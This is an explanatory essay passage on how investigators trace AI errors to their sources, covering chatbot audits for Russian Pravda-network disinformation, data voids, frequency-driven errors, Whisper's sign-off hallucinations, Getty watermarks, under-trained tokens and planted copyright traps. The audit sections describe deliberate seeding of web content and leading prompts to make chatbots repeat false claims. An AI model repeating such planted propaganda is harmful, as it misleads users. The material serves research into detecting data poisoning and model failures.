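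NewsGuard defends its choices in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. It argues that leading and malicious prompts reflect real use because some people come to chatbots with an agenda. It also tests claims in the month when they are spreading, and expects a later replication to find fewer errors because debunking articles will have appeared. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's prompts almost seven weeks after the audit came out, so the delay may explain part of the difference. They complain that NewsGuard never published its full set of prompts, and NewsGuard replies that it shares prompts with researchers on request. NewsGuard's defences of its prompts and timing are reasonable, but they concern how vulnerable chatbots are, and a prompt that contains the false claim is a poor way to find out where a chatbot learned it.

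### Gaps in credible coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, topics with so little reliable information that a search returns whatever is there. They show in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025) that all 34 answers with Pravda links came from five narrow questions, and that 28 of those answers came from Copilot. The best evidence is that Copilot linked to Pravda all eight times when asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia, but never when asked the same question about Ukraine, where the mainstream press has often debunked the story.

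This is good evidence about citations, but it doesn't explain most of the false answers. Seventeen of the 21 answers that confirmed a claim had no Pravda link. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, judging by the published percentages, and it never linked to Pravda. Copilot, which had nearly all the links, rarely confirmed a claim. Gemini's errors could have come from other pages, pages it didn't cite, training, or a tendency to answer yes.

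NewsGuard's figures have a similar gap. Its 33% amounts to 151 answers, but only 56 answers of any kind, including some that debunked the claim, linked to the Pravda network. So at least 95 of the 151 had no such link, in some cases because two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. Even a close match between an answer and a Pravda article would be weak evidence that the network was the source, because the network copies its stories from elsewhere.

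Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the Pravda network had successfully groomed the models, links to it would appear across all kinds of questions. But a model that had absorbed Pravda's articles in training could repeat their claims without linking to anything. It would be most likely to do so on obscure topics, where the training text contained little to contradict them. Errors concentrated on obscure topics are therefore about as probable if the model learned the claims in training as if it retrieved them. A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation, since someone may fill it on purpose, as Guerra and colleagues did. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, blames the same gaps in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

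The smaller study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It has 416 answers but only 13 questions, and different questions could have given a different result. A side comparison of versions, in *Model comparison* (2025), found that ChatGPT-4o confirmed false claims in three of 52 answers (6%) and ChatGPT-4o-mini in none. But if three errors fell at random between the two models, all three would land on the same one about a quarter of the time.

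Most importantly, neither audit reports a run with search switched off. *Additional methodological details* (2025) explains that Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot choose whether to search, because ordinary users do the same. So neither their 5% nor NewsGuard's 33% can show how many of the network's articles were in the models' training text.

### Removing the pages

Audits from 2026 still found Russian material in chatbots' answers. Demos took 50 claims from a different outlet, a sanctioned organisation that poses as a human-rights group. According to Nilsson-Julien, five models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose topics with almost no mainstream coverage, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. The 70% figure is not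 comparable with the 5%, because GDI also counted answers that attributed the claim to Russia or questioned it.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude cited Russian state media reports of 19 July, and Mistral answered in one run that Russia had control "as of August 2026". The claim was only weeks old, so it must have come from a search or from the question. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from flat confirmation to a statement that there was no evidence.

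GDI also tried removing the suspected source by excluding 191 sites from Claude's searches. The number of answers for which those sites appeared in the results fell from 30 of 34 to one, while agreement with the claims hardly changed (the two counts were 10 and 13 of 34). If the excluded sites had been the only cause, agreement should have fallen sharply. But other pages could have contained the same claims, and the question itself may have suggested the answer. With so few answers, the test could also miss a change of 20 percentage points by chance. A better test would remove every page that contains the claim, whoever published it, and add a run with no search.

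Some developers have acted without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the makers of an open model filtered the Pravda domains out of its training text, and cites NewsGuard's audit among the reasons. That is a sensible precaution, and it also means they could run the retraining test by training a second model with those domains left in and asking both models the same neutral questions without search.

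## Testing whether errors follow how common a text is

If a model still gives a wrong answer when the question is neutral and search is switched off, the cause is probably in its training. One hypothesis, which doesn't depend on any particular web page, is that the model favours wording that was common in its training text, even on a task with one fixed answer, such as decoding a cipher or counting legs. If so, it should make more errors when the right answer is unusual text, and its wrong answers should resemble common text. The resemblance is better evidence because it is more specific to this hypothesis. More errors on unusual text could have many causes, since unusual items are often harder anyway.

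### How a common phrase beats the right one

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derive the hypothesis from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of each possible output is proportional to a product:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well the output fits the input, and the second is how common the output is as text. On a task with one right answer, the second factor shouldn't matter, since every wrong answer has a fit of zero. But neural networks rarely learn exact zeros, so a wrong answer can score higher than the right one if it is common enough.

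Suppose a model has learned rot-13 well but not perfectly. Rot-13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and people use it in online forums to hide spoilers. Someone encodes "They are building a mouse", and the last word becomes "zbhfr", which is one letter different from "ubhfr", the encoding of "house".

| Candidate | Fit with "zbhfr" | Probability after "building a" | Product |
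|---|---|---|---|
| mouse (right) | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| house (wrong) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The wrong word comes out about 11 times as likely as the right one. If the model learns the cipher better, and the fit of "house" drops to 0.0001, the right word becomes 9 times as likely as the wrong one. So a bias toward common wording should be visible only where the model is unsure, and a model that has mastered a task may show none. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text will behave roughly as if it multiplied these two numbers, not that it actually does so.

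### Ciphers, lists and letter counts

They predicted from this argument that accuracy would fall when the right output is improbable, when the task is rare in Internet text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is improbable. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Most of these have a simple procedure that works equally well whatever the words are.

The sentences came in three sets. The first, the probable set, had 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, an older language model, RoBERTa, replaced some of the words with improbable ones that still fitted the grammar, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Each new word had as many letters and tokens as the old one. For the third, the improbable set, the researchers shuffled all but the first and last words of each sentence in the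 second set, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The second and third sets contain the same words, so rarer or longer words can't explain a difference in accuracy between them.

The table gives some of GPT-4's results. The letter-counting figures come from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which restates the work.

| Task | What differs | Accuracy, common case | Accuracy, rare case |
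|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | Probability of the decoded sentence | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the reversed list | 97% | 53% |
| Count the letters in a list | The answer is 30 or 29 | 97% | 17% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Usual rules or a rare variant | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a message in rot-13 | Probability of the original sentence | 21% | 11% |

The predictions held up, but the accuracies alone don't show that GPT-4 was substituting common text for rare text. Showing that requires reading the wrong answers, and the examples that McCoy and colleagues print are mixed. Some fit the hypothesis. For example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters in a list of 29, and 30 is the more common number. Also, when it had to decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a rare cipher with a shift of 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse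 yet", which is fluent English but mostly unrelated to the input.

An arithmetic example fits less well. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and get 622.4. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The rarity of the second formula may well have made the task harder, but GPT-4 did not fall back on the familiar formula, which would have given 622.4 again.

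### Reasoning models

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models but still showed the tendency. Training by reward on reasoning problems might have removed it, since that training rewards right answers rather than likely text. The model's accuracy at decoding ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

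At first, the effect of task rarity nearly disappeared in o1-preview. Earlier models were much better at making acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. Scores this close to the maximum can't reveal a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also decoded sentences less accurately with a shift of 12 than with the common shift of 13, but only when the decoded sentence was not highly probable. This is consistent with the Bayesian argument, in which common wording matters only when the model is unsure.

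They also counted the tokens that o1-preview used before answering. On acronyms, it used far more for the rare version, although it got nearly all of both versions right. Investigators can therefore look for an effect of frequency in token counts when a model makes too few errors to study. But on three of the five pairs of tasks, the common and rare versions took about the same number of tokens. The sentence sets may also be less closely matched for o1-preview, because the 2023 study matched them for the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and o1 uses a newer one.

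### Altering a familiar item

A sharper test changes one detail of an item the model knows well. If the model still gives the answer to the original, that wrong answer is evidence of what it has learned. The 12221 in the wolves-and-cougars problem is an error of this kind, since the problem was an ordinary multiplication with one unusual instruction. The largest tests use pictures, where people can see the right answer at a glance.

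*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with three legs and an Adidas logo with four stripes. The questions were neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?" The models were right every time on unaltered pictures, but their accuracy averaged 17.05% on altered ones. The familiar answer made up 75.70% of all answers, or roughly nine in ten of the wrong ones. This fraction is inexact because the accuracy figure includes some unaltered optical illusions.

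Removing the background from the pictures raised accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers to 35.12%. This intervention on the input supports the idea that recognising the subject triggers the familiar answer. But familiar answers fell by about 41 percentage points, while right answers rose by only 21. Other wrong counts must have replaced about half of the familiar answers that disappeared, so the models were also poor at counting, which the familiar answers had partly hidden.

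How common something is in the training data cannot explain all of these errors. The researchers invented one of the seven kinds of picture, a grid in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern except in one cell. Of the models' wrong answers about that cell, 56.02% matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. The models could not have learned this pattern from the web, so they must have inferred it from the picture itself.

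A model could also say "four" of a five-legged dog simply because it overlooked a leg. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, provide better evidence against this explanation. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each an ordinary picture and a copy with a different number of ears, wheels or other parts, and mostly kept the numbers small, because models count small numbers best. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered pictures were not much harder to see. (The human figures are majority votes of 25 people per picture, and one person alone would probably do slightly worse.)

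In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the familiar number. Each question had four options, so a model choosing at random among the three wrong ones would have picked the familiar number about a third of the time. The most informative result is that the models gave the familiar number more often after the researchers removed parts (64–67% of answers) than after they added them (22–36%). Overlooking parts would make a model count too few, so it can't explain why the familiar answer was more common when a part was missing, as when a model counts four legs on a three-legged dog.

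Newer models still make these errors, and simple remedies had little effect. A warning that some images were digitally altered raised average accuracy to only 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points. Larger models relied less on the familiar number in most of the families Alzahrani and colleagues tested, but Vo and colleagues found the opposite in two older families.

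*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on original pictures to 46.7% on altered ones, averaged over five subject areas. But the paper's main prompts remind the model of the usual fact before asking the question, so a familiar answer may come from the prompt, as with NewsGuard's leading prompts.

### When the common answer is false

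In the examples so far, the common text is true and the model applies it in the wrong place, but common text can also be false. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built a test of such cases called TruthfulQA. It has 817 questions that people often answer with a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Many people would say you get arthritis, but there is no good evidence for this. Lin, Hilton and Evans called a model's wrong answer an "imitative falsehood" if the model gives it because such statements are likely in its training text.

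TruthfulQA chose many of its questions by trying candidates on GPT-3 and dropping most of those the model answered correctly. This could simply collect oddly worded questions that confuse the model, so the paper had to address the possibility that the errors had nothing to do with popular beliefs.

They first compared models of different sizes. A larger model predicts its training text better, so it should reproduce common misconceptions more faithfully. The larger models were generally less truthful, even in model families that had not been used to select the questions. For the second check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same sentence structure. In an invented example, "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" might become "What happens if you wash your hands a lot?" If the structure had confused the larger models, they should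 have done worse than the smaller ones on these questions too, but they did better. Rewording the original questions left the scores much the same.

These checks make odd wording an unlikely explanation, but Lin, Hilton and Evans did not count how often each misconception occurred in the training text. The original questions also can't settle much about a current model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA questions have also been public for five years, so a good score may only mean that a model has seen the answers. An investigator today would need new questions, each with a matched piece of trivia.

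### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, study the opposite situation, in which the training text hardly mentions the fact. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from any pattern.

Suppose a model's training text contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Albert Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two obscure people. The singleton rate is the share of statements about someone who appears only once, here 2 in 10, or 20%. Alan Turing found that this share is a good estimate of the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. About 20% of further birthday statements should therefore concern people who don't appear in the training text. The model can only guess their birthdays, and a guess is right about once in 365 times.

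For large collections of text, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), or the smallest such number if questions differ. *N* is the number of statements in the training text, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is the mismatch between the probabilities it assigns and how often things occur. With ten statements, the third term is so large that the lower bound on the error rate is negative. With 100 million statements, the third term is about 1.5 percentage points and 2/*E* is about half a point, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 18%, minus δ.

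The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that people ask about subjects in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The most important assumption is that δ is small. This is reasonable for a base model, which has had only pretraining, because pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", which avoids the errors but makes the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had too little reason to teach this, because most popular tests give no credit for such an answer.

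The two obscure people matter because they indicate how many other people the text has left out, even though the model might remember both of them. The theorem therefore predicts a rate of error over many questions. It can't explain any particular wrong birthday, which might just as well come from a misprint on a web page or from confusion with someone of a similar name.

Repeating the question helps to separate these causes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, which suggests it was guessing rather than repeating a misprint from its training data. Three identical answers would have been less conclusive, since a model that is guessing may produce the same guess each time.

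### When an error appears during training

Everything so far concerns finished models. Researchers who train their own model can also test a proposed cause by saving copies during training and checking when an error begins.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small model with the OPT design on 100 million words. They tested it at intervals on BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 67 classes. A model passes on a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In 34 classes, the model favored the grammatical sentences on average both early and late in training. In nine, it favored the ungrammatical sentences early and the grammatical ones late. In the other 24, it favored the ungrammatical sentences in both periods, though in one of these it had switched to the grammatical ones by the very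 end of training. Its average preference never switched from grammatical to ungrammatical sentences between the two periods.

Their explanation is that a model first learns which words tend to follow each other, and only later learns connections across a whole sentence. One of their examples compares "Patrick is irritating to talk to", which is grammatical, with "Patrick is about to talk to", which is not. Telling them apart requires connecting "irritating" with the missing object at the end. But in a large collection of American English, "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating". A model that uses only neighbouring words will rate the wrong sentence as more likely, and by their explanation it takes a very long time to unlearn this.

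The timing fits, because the wrong preferences and the lasting correct ones seem to have formed in the same period, when simple word statistics should matter most. On average, the wrong ones became established after about 5,500 of 30,800 training steps and the correct ones after about 7,400, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The corrections in the other nine classes came at around 20,000 steps. If something late in training, such as a batch of badly written text, had caused the wrong preferences, they should have appeared later than the correct ones.

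The evidence for the word-pair explanation is weaker. Manna and colleagues already knew the results when they judged by inspection whether the word pairs in each class could explain the model's preference. Of the 24 classes with wrong preferences, they set aside five in which the preference was very slight and five in which the sentences were badly matched or strange. They judged that 12 of the remaining 14 fitted the explanation. They plan to build a word-pair model and compare its preferences with those of OPT, which would be a much better test. Their measure for each class also adds up the surprise over all 1,000 sentence pairs, so a few very strange sentences could change the result. The model was trained on only 100 million words, which is very little by current standards, and training on far more text may correct the same early mistakes.

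### Separating frequency from difficulty

One of the classes that Manna and colleagues set aside illustrates the main confound in this kind of research. It contrasts "Robert has saluted" with the ungrammatical "Robert has gone to". The model tends to prefer the ungrammatical sentences, but this may only be because the test's designers happened to use rare verbs in the grammatical sentences and common phrases such as "go to" in the others. An investigator could easily mistake this preference for a gap in the model's grammar.

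More often, the rare item is harder for a reason other than its rarity. Rare words, for instance, tend to be longer and have more tokens, so McCoy and colleagues matched their replacement words on length and token count. They also tested a rare task that ought to be easier than the common one, comparing rot-13 with rot-2, which moves each letter only two places. A person would find rot-2 easier, yet both GPT models did far better with rot-13, which is about 60 times as common in Internet text. But rot-13 has an advantage besides being common. The alphabet has 26 letters, so applying rot-13 twice restores the original message, and a model can use the same table of letters to encode and decode. Every example of encoding or decoding is therefore practice for both, which isn't true of rot-2.

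Errors only partly follow familiarity across the subjects Vo and colleagues tested. They list the subjects from most to least popular, and average accuracy rises from 2.12% for animals to 6.13% for logos, 9.25% for flags and 26.25% for chess pieces, as one would expect if familiarity causes errors. But accuracy drops to 2.26% for game boards, which come next. Counting the lines of a Go board is hard in itself, so the series mixes familiarity with difficulty, and the steady rise over the first four subjects may be partly luck.

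The measure of frequency is also uncertain. Outsiders can count how often something occurs on the web, or use another language model to estimate how probable a sentence is, but neither method shows how often it appeared in a commercial model's training data. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages, repeat sources they value, and add text written by other models. A cipher that is rare on the web could be common in a set of practice problems made for post-training. Even Manna and colleagues, who had the whole training text, took their word frequencies from a different collection. When questions involve pictures, a model could have learned a fact such as the number of legs on a chicken from either photographs or text. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" in their questions with "animal" and found almost no change. This suggests that the picture triggers the familiar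 number, but it doesn't show where the model learned it.

The cleanest way to separate frequency from difficulty is to change how often an item occurs in training without changing the item itself. A researcher could train two copies of a small model, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with enough rot-2 messages added to make that cipher as common as rot-13. If frequency caused the errors, most of the accuracy gap between the two ciphers should disappear in the second copy. Any remaining gap would have to come from the ciphers themselves.

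## Wrong phrases that point to a particular source

A text's frequency can explain a whole class of errors, but it doesn't identify the page that caused a particular one. To find that page, an investigator needs a tracer, a wrong output distinctive enough to follow back to its origin. A good tracer is rare, two people are unlikely to invent it independently, and its first appearance is on record. The mapmakers' hamlet and the dictionary's invented word met all three conditions because their creators designed them to, but mistakes that enter training text by accident usually fail at least one.

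The investigator first finds the earliest use of the phrase and lists the later copies, since a model could have learned it from any of them. The investigator then tests models whose training ended before the phrase appeared and models trained afterwards. If the older models produce it too, a model can invent the phrase without having seen it. Finally, the investigator tries similar phrases that are just as odd but unpublished. If a model writes "vegetative light microscopy" as readily as the published phrase, it is accepting odd phrases in general, and its use of the published one is not evidence that it learned it from a particular source.

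### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy forms an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a sample, but there is no technique called "vegetative electron microscopy". In November 2022 a Russian chemist writing under a pseudonym pointed out the phrase in a paper on wastewater. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, found it in several others, most of which had authors from Iran. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site about withdrawn research, reported his guess that the phrase came from a 1959 article, which has "vegetative" in its left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in its right. A program that read straight across the page would have joined them. Magazinov suggested that an AI model had learned the phrase this way and written it into text that other authors then plagiarised.

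Readers of the story offered a simpler explanation. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a typing or translation error could turn one into the other. Retraction Watch covered this explanation in a second story the same month. It would explain why the phrase appears in papers by Iranian authors, and it fits a correction in which one journal changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) also dates the phrase to Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. No language model in 2017 could have written a scientific abstract, so the phrase probably came from a typing or translation error in at least the 2017 paper.

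If this is right, the phrase is weaker evidence of a particular source than it seemed. Several authors could have made the same slip independently, like the scribes who might each have written "divina", so the 22 papers that contained the phrase by April 2025 need not have taken it from each other or from a language model. Elsevier, which published one of the papers, even defended the phrase as intentional. It told Retraction Watch that the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the structures were bacterial cellulose. Elsevier later issued a correction.

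Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently wrote the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable completions all contained the phrase. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 produced it too. After comparing what developers had disclosed about the models' training text, the researchers named Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages, as the most likely source.

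Common Crawl is a reasonable guess, but the tests can't single it out. GPT-3 is over a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare text, so size alone might explain the difference. BERT is a poor comparison because it fills gaps in a text and doesn't normally write continuations. Snoswell and colleagues also report no tests of neighbouring phrases.

Even if Common Crawl is the right archive, the pages that OpenAI took from it for GPT-3 could include the 1959 scan, the 2017 paper or both, because they date from 2016 to 2019. Letting the model continue past the phrase could help show which source it learned from. After learning from the scan, it might go on with more scraps about bacterial cell walls, whereas a model that had learned from the papers would more likely write an ordinary sentence about laboratory methods.

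| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The words stand side by side in a 1959 article | The printed page | Documented |
| Software merged the two columns | The article comes up in a Google search for the phrase | Inferred, but likely |
| Scientific papers used the phrase from 2017 | The papers | Documented |
| A Persian dot put it there | The spelling, the authors' nationality, one correction to "scanning" | Inferred, with good support |
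| GPT-3 writes the phrase and GPT-2 doesn't | Completion tests | Documented, without published counts |
| GPT-3 learned it from Common Crawl | Comparison of training sets | Inferred |
| Language models spread it to later papers | More papers used it in the 2020s | Inferred and untested |

### Sign-offs over silence

Speech recognition offers cleaner evidence, because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is blank, and any text the program writes must come largely from what it has learned. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper (the large-v3 version) on 301,317 recordings of noise, animals, machines and silence. Whisper wrote text for 40.3% of them. Of these false transcripts, 24.76% were "thank you", 10.32% were "thanks for watching", 0.46% (about 560) were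 "subtitles by the amara org community", and 0.02% were "hello everyone welcome to my channel". Barański and colleagues infer that Whisper learned from transcripts of videos.

The particular sound usually had little effect on what Whisper wrote. When 200 of the recordings were cut or lengthened, at most 31% of the resulting false transcripts matched what Whisper had written for the original. A few outputs do follow the sound. "Meow" made up 0.48% of outputs, and some of those recordings presumably contained cat sounds.

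Some of these phrases identify a source much better than others. People say "thank you" everywhere, and "thanks for watching" points to videos in general. The subtitle credit is much more useful because it names Amara, a website where volunteers subtitle videos. The credit appears as text that nobody reads aloud, often over closing music, so a model that learned from such subtitles would learn to write the credit when it heard no speech. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) records a German equivalent, a line beginning "Untertitel von" ("Subtitles by") that Whisper added to the end of an interview.

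An odd phrase helps identify a source only if its origin is recognisable. Whisper wrote "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" slightly more often than it wrote the Amara credit, and a simple model of English assigned both extremely low probabilities. But anyone might say the first phrase in any video, so it doesn't point to a particular source.

The credit is strong evidence that subtitles containing it were in the training data of some version of Whisper. It doesn't show which website the videos came from, because people copy subtitle files along with videos. Nor can Amara's share of the training data be estimated from the credit's 0.46% share of the text Whisper produced from noise. OpenAI also trained large-v3 partly on transcripts produced by its predecessor, large-v2, so large-v3 could have learned the credit from large-v2's mistakes.

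The 40.3% applies only to recordings without speech. Koenecke and colleagues found unsupported text in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts of people talking, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

### Watermarks in the High Court

Getty Images, a photo agency, puts a grey banner with its name over the pictures on its websites and supplies copies without the banner only to customers with a licence. Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, sometimes drew a distorted version of the banner on new pictures, including one for a user who had asked only for a photo of two girls hugging. Getty sued, and the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) sets out unusually detailed evidence about the cause.

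The two sides' technical experts agreed that the watermarks appeared because Stability's model had trained on images that carried them. They also thought the training data probably included many different pictures with the watermark, because if it had been on only one picture, repeated many times, the model would have memorised the whole picture.

Getty's expert, Hany Farid, obtained Getty Images watermarks from versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 with prompts containing "news photo". In each version, the only watermark of iStock, a Getty subsidiary that sells illustrations, came from a prompt containing "vector art". The logo matched the kind of picture, which a general tendency to put logos on professional-looking pictures wouldn't explain, though one iStock image per version is a small sample.

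Changes to the training data also suggest that the watermarks came from training images. From version 1.2, the developers filtered out images that a program rated more than 50% likely to have a watermark. Versions up to 2.1 still produced watermarks, and the experts agreed that even the best filter would miss some watermarked images. Farid's team produced no watermarks in 2,600 attempts with two later versions, 1.6 and XL, although Getty's other experiments produced four. The versions differed in other ways too, so better filtering may not be the only reason for the decline.

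A watermark identifies the owner of a picture, but the developer may have found the picture somewhere else. In an internal discussion of a watermarked test image, someone at Stability blamed "people copying Getty images to Pinterest". The judge, Joanna Smith, was careful about tying an image to a particular model. She refused to attribute one watermarked picture to Stable Diffusion because the person who posted it had mentioned three different generators, and she disregarded another because it came from a version still in development.

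The legal result was narrow. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any of it took place in the United Kingdom, so Smith had to decide whether the watermarks infringed Getty's trade marks. She found that a few watermarks from early versions of the model did. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* reports that there was no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated one, but she accepted examples from elsewhere because nothing suggested that the model behaves differently abroad.

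She also rejected the claim that the model was itself an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, she did so because the model doesn't store them. She gave Getty permission to appeal on that point in December 2025, according to an article on Mondaq. A watermark can therefore be excellent evidence of what a model trained on without settling the copyright question.

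### The same watermark from two systems

*Dreaming in Watermarks*, a Duke University blog post by Toback, makes a larger claim with less evidence. It reports that ChatGPT and Gemini produced the same picture with the same watermark when given the same prompt, using an aspirin molecule as the example. According to Toback, Jessica Nash, a software scientist at Duke, attributes the match to both systems having trained on LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned web images.

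The match could also have come about in other ways. OpenAI and Google could have collected the picture from the web separately, the chatbots could have fetched it in a search, or one system could have trained on pictures made by the other.

Separate collection is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. By the reasoning of the experts in the Getty case, a model that reproduces a whole picture, watermark included, has probably seen many copies of it. A picture with many copies on the web will turn up in almost any large collection, so the match is about as likely if the companies made their own collections as if they both used LAION.

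It would be easier to rule out a search, by asking again with search off and comparing the files. A fetched picture should match the original exactly, while a generator that has memorised a picture usually reproduces it with small differences. Evidence for LAION would require something found only there, such as a picture with a wrong caption that no other collection contains. Toback reports no such test and no search of LAION for the picture. If the two outputs really were identical, it is fair to conclude that both systems somehow had access to the same picture, but not that they shared a dataset.

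### Tokens that a model hardly ever saw

Some strange errors are evidence that text was missing from a model's training data. Developers build the tokenizer first, often from a different collection of text, and any string that is common enough there gets its own token. If the string then rarely appears in the model's training text, the model never learns how to use the token. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own token in the GPT-2 tokenizer. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to such tokens, which some models can't repeat when asked.

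Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, use a model's internal numbers to detect under-trained tokens, which rarely occurred in its training. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the model's calculations. Training normally adjusts this list whenever the token occurs in the input, and many developers also use a setting that steadily shrinks the numbers towards zero. The input embedding of a token that rarely occurs therefore stays small. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, Land and Bartolo instead compare each token with tokens known to be unused. They then ask the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens in the vocabulary, and count a token as under-trained if the probability of repeating it stays below 1%.

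The method could be checked on OLMo, an open model, because OLMo's makers supplied counts of how often each token occurred in training. The embeddings tracked these counts closely for both common and rare tokens.

Models with similar tokenizers can have very different numbers of under-trained tokens if their training text differs. GPT-NeoX and Pythia, whose tokenizer was built from the same collection of text they were trained on, had 10 and 14 under-trained tokens among 993 candidates. OLMo, which uses much the same tokenizer but different training text, had 178. Size can't explain the gap between Pythia and OLMo, since both models have about 7 billion parameters. Similarly, "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself.

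An investigator can sometimes trace a token to a single file when the tokenizer's training text is public. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a code-writing model, to one document that repeated a string of run-together Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Other tokens came from a list of Wordle solutions that included Swiss German words.

With closed models, researchers could only ask the model to repeat a string and see whether it failed. Mistral's "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Meta's Llama 2, which supports an earlier suspicion, based on a leak, that Mistral had built it from Llama 2. The failures alone would show only that the two models shared a tokenizer and had similar gaps in training. GPT-4o had under-trained tokens that seem to come from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. This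 suggests the advertisements were common in the text used to build its tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model, perhaps because OpenAI had filtered them out.

### Planted phrases

Authors who want to know whether a developer has trained on their work can plant text in it as a tracer. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested this by planting sequences in the training text of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used another model, LLaMA-2 7B, to generate sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, ranging from fairly ordinary text to near-gibberish. They inserted each sequence between 1 and 1,000 times at random points in a different public-domain book. Training included two passes over the books.

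They didn't expect the model to recite the traps. Instead they measured its loss, which is low when the model finds a text easy to predict, and divided it by the loss of the model that had written the sequence:

score = loss of the model under test / loss of the reference model

Dividing the tested model's loss by the reference model's loss corrects for text that any model would predict easily. For example, a sequence with a loss of 4.5 in the tested model and 5.0 in the reference model scores 0.9. If similar sequences that nobody planted score around 1.0, the lower score is a sign that the tested model memorized the sequence.

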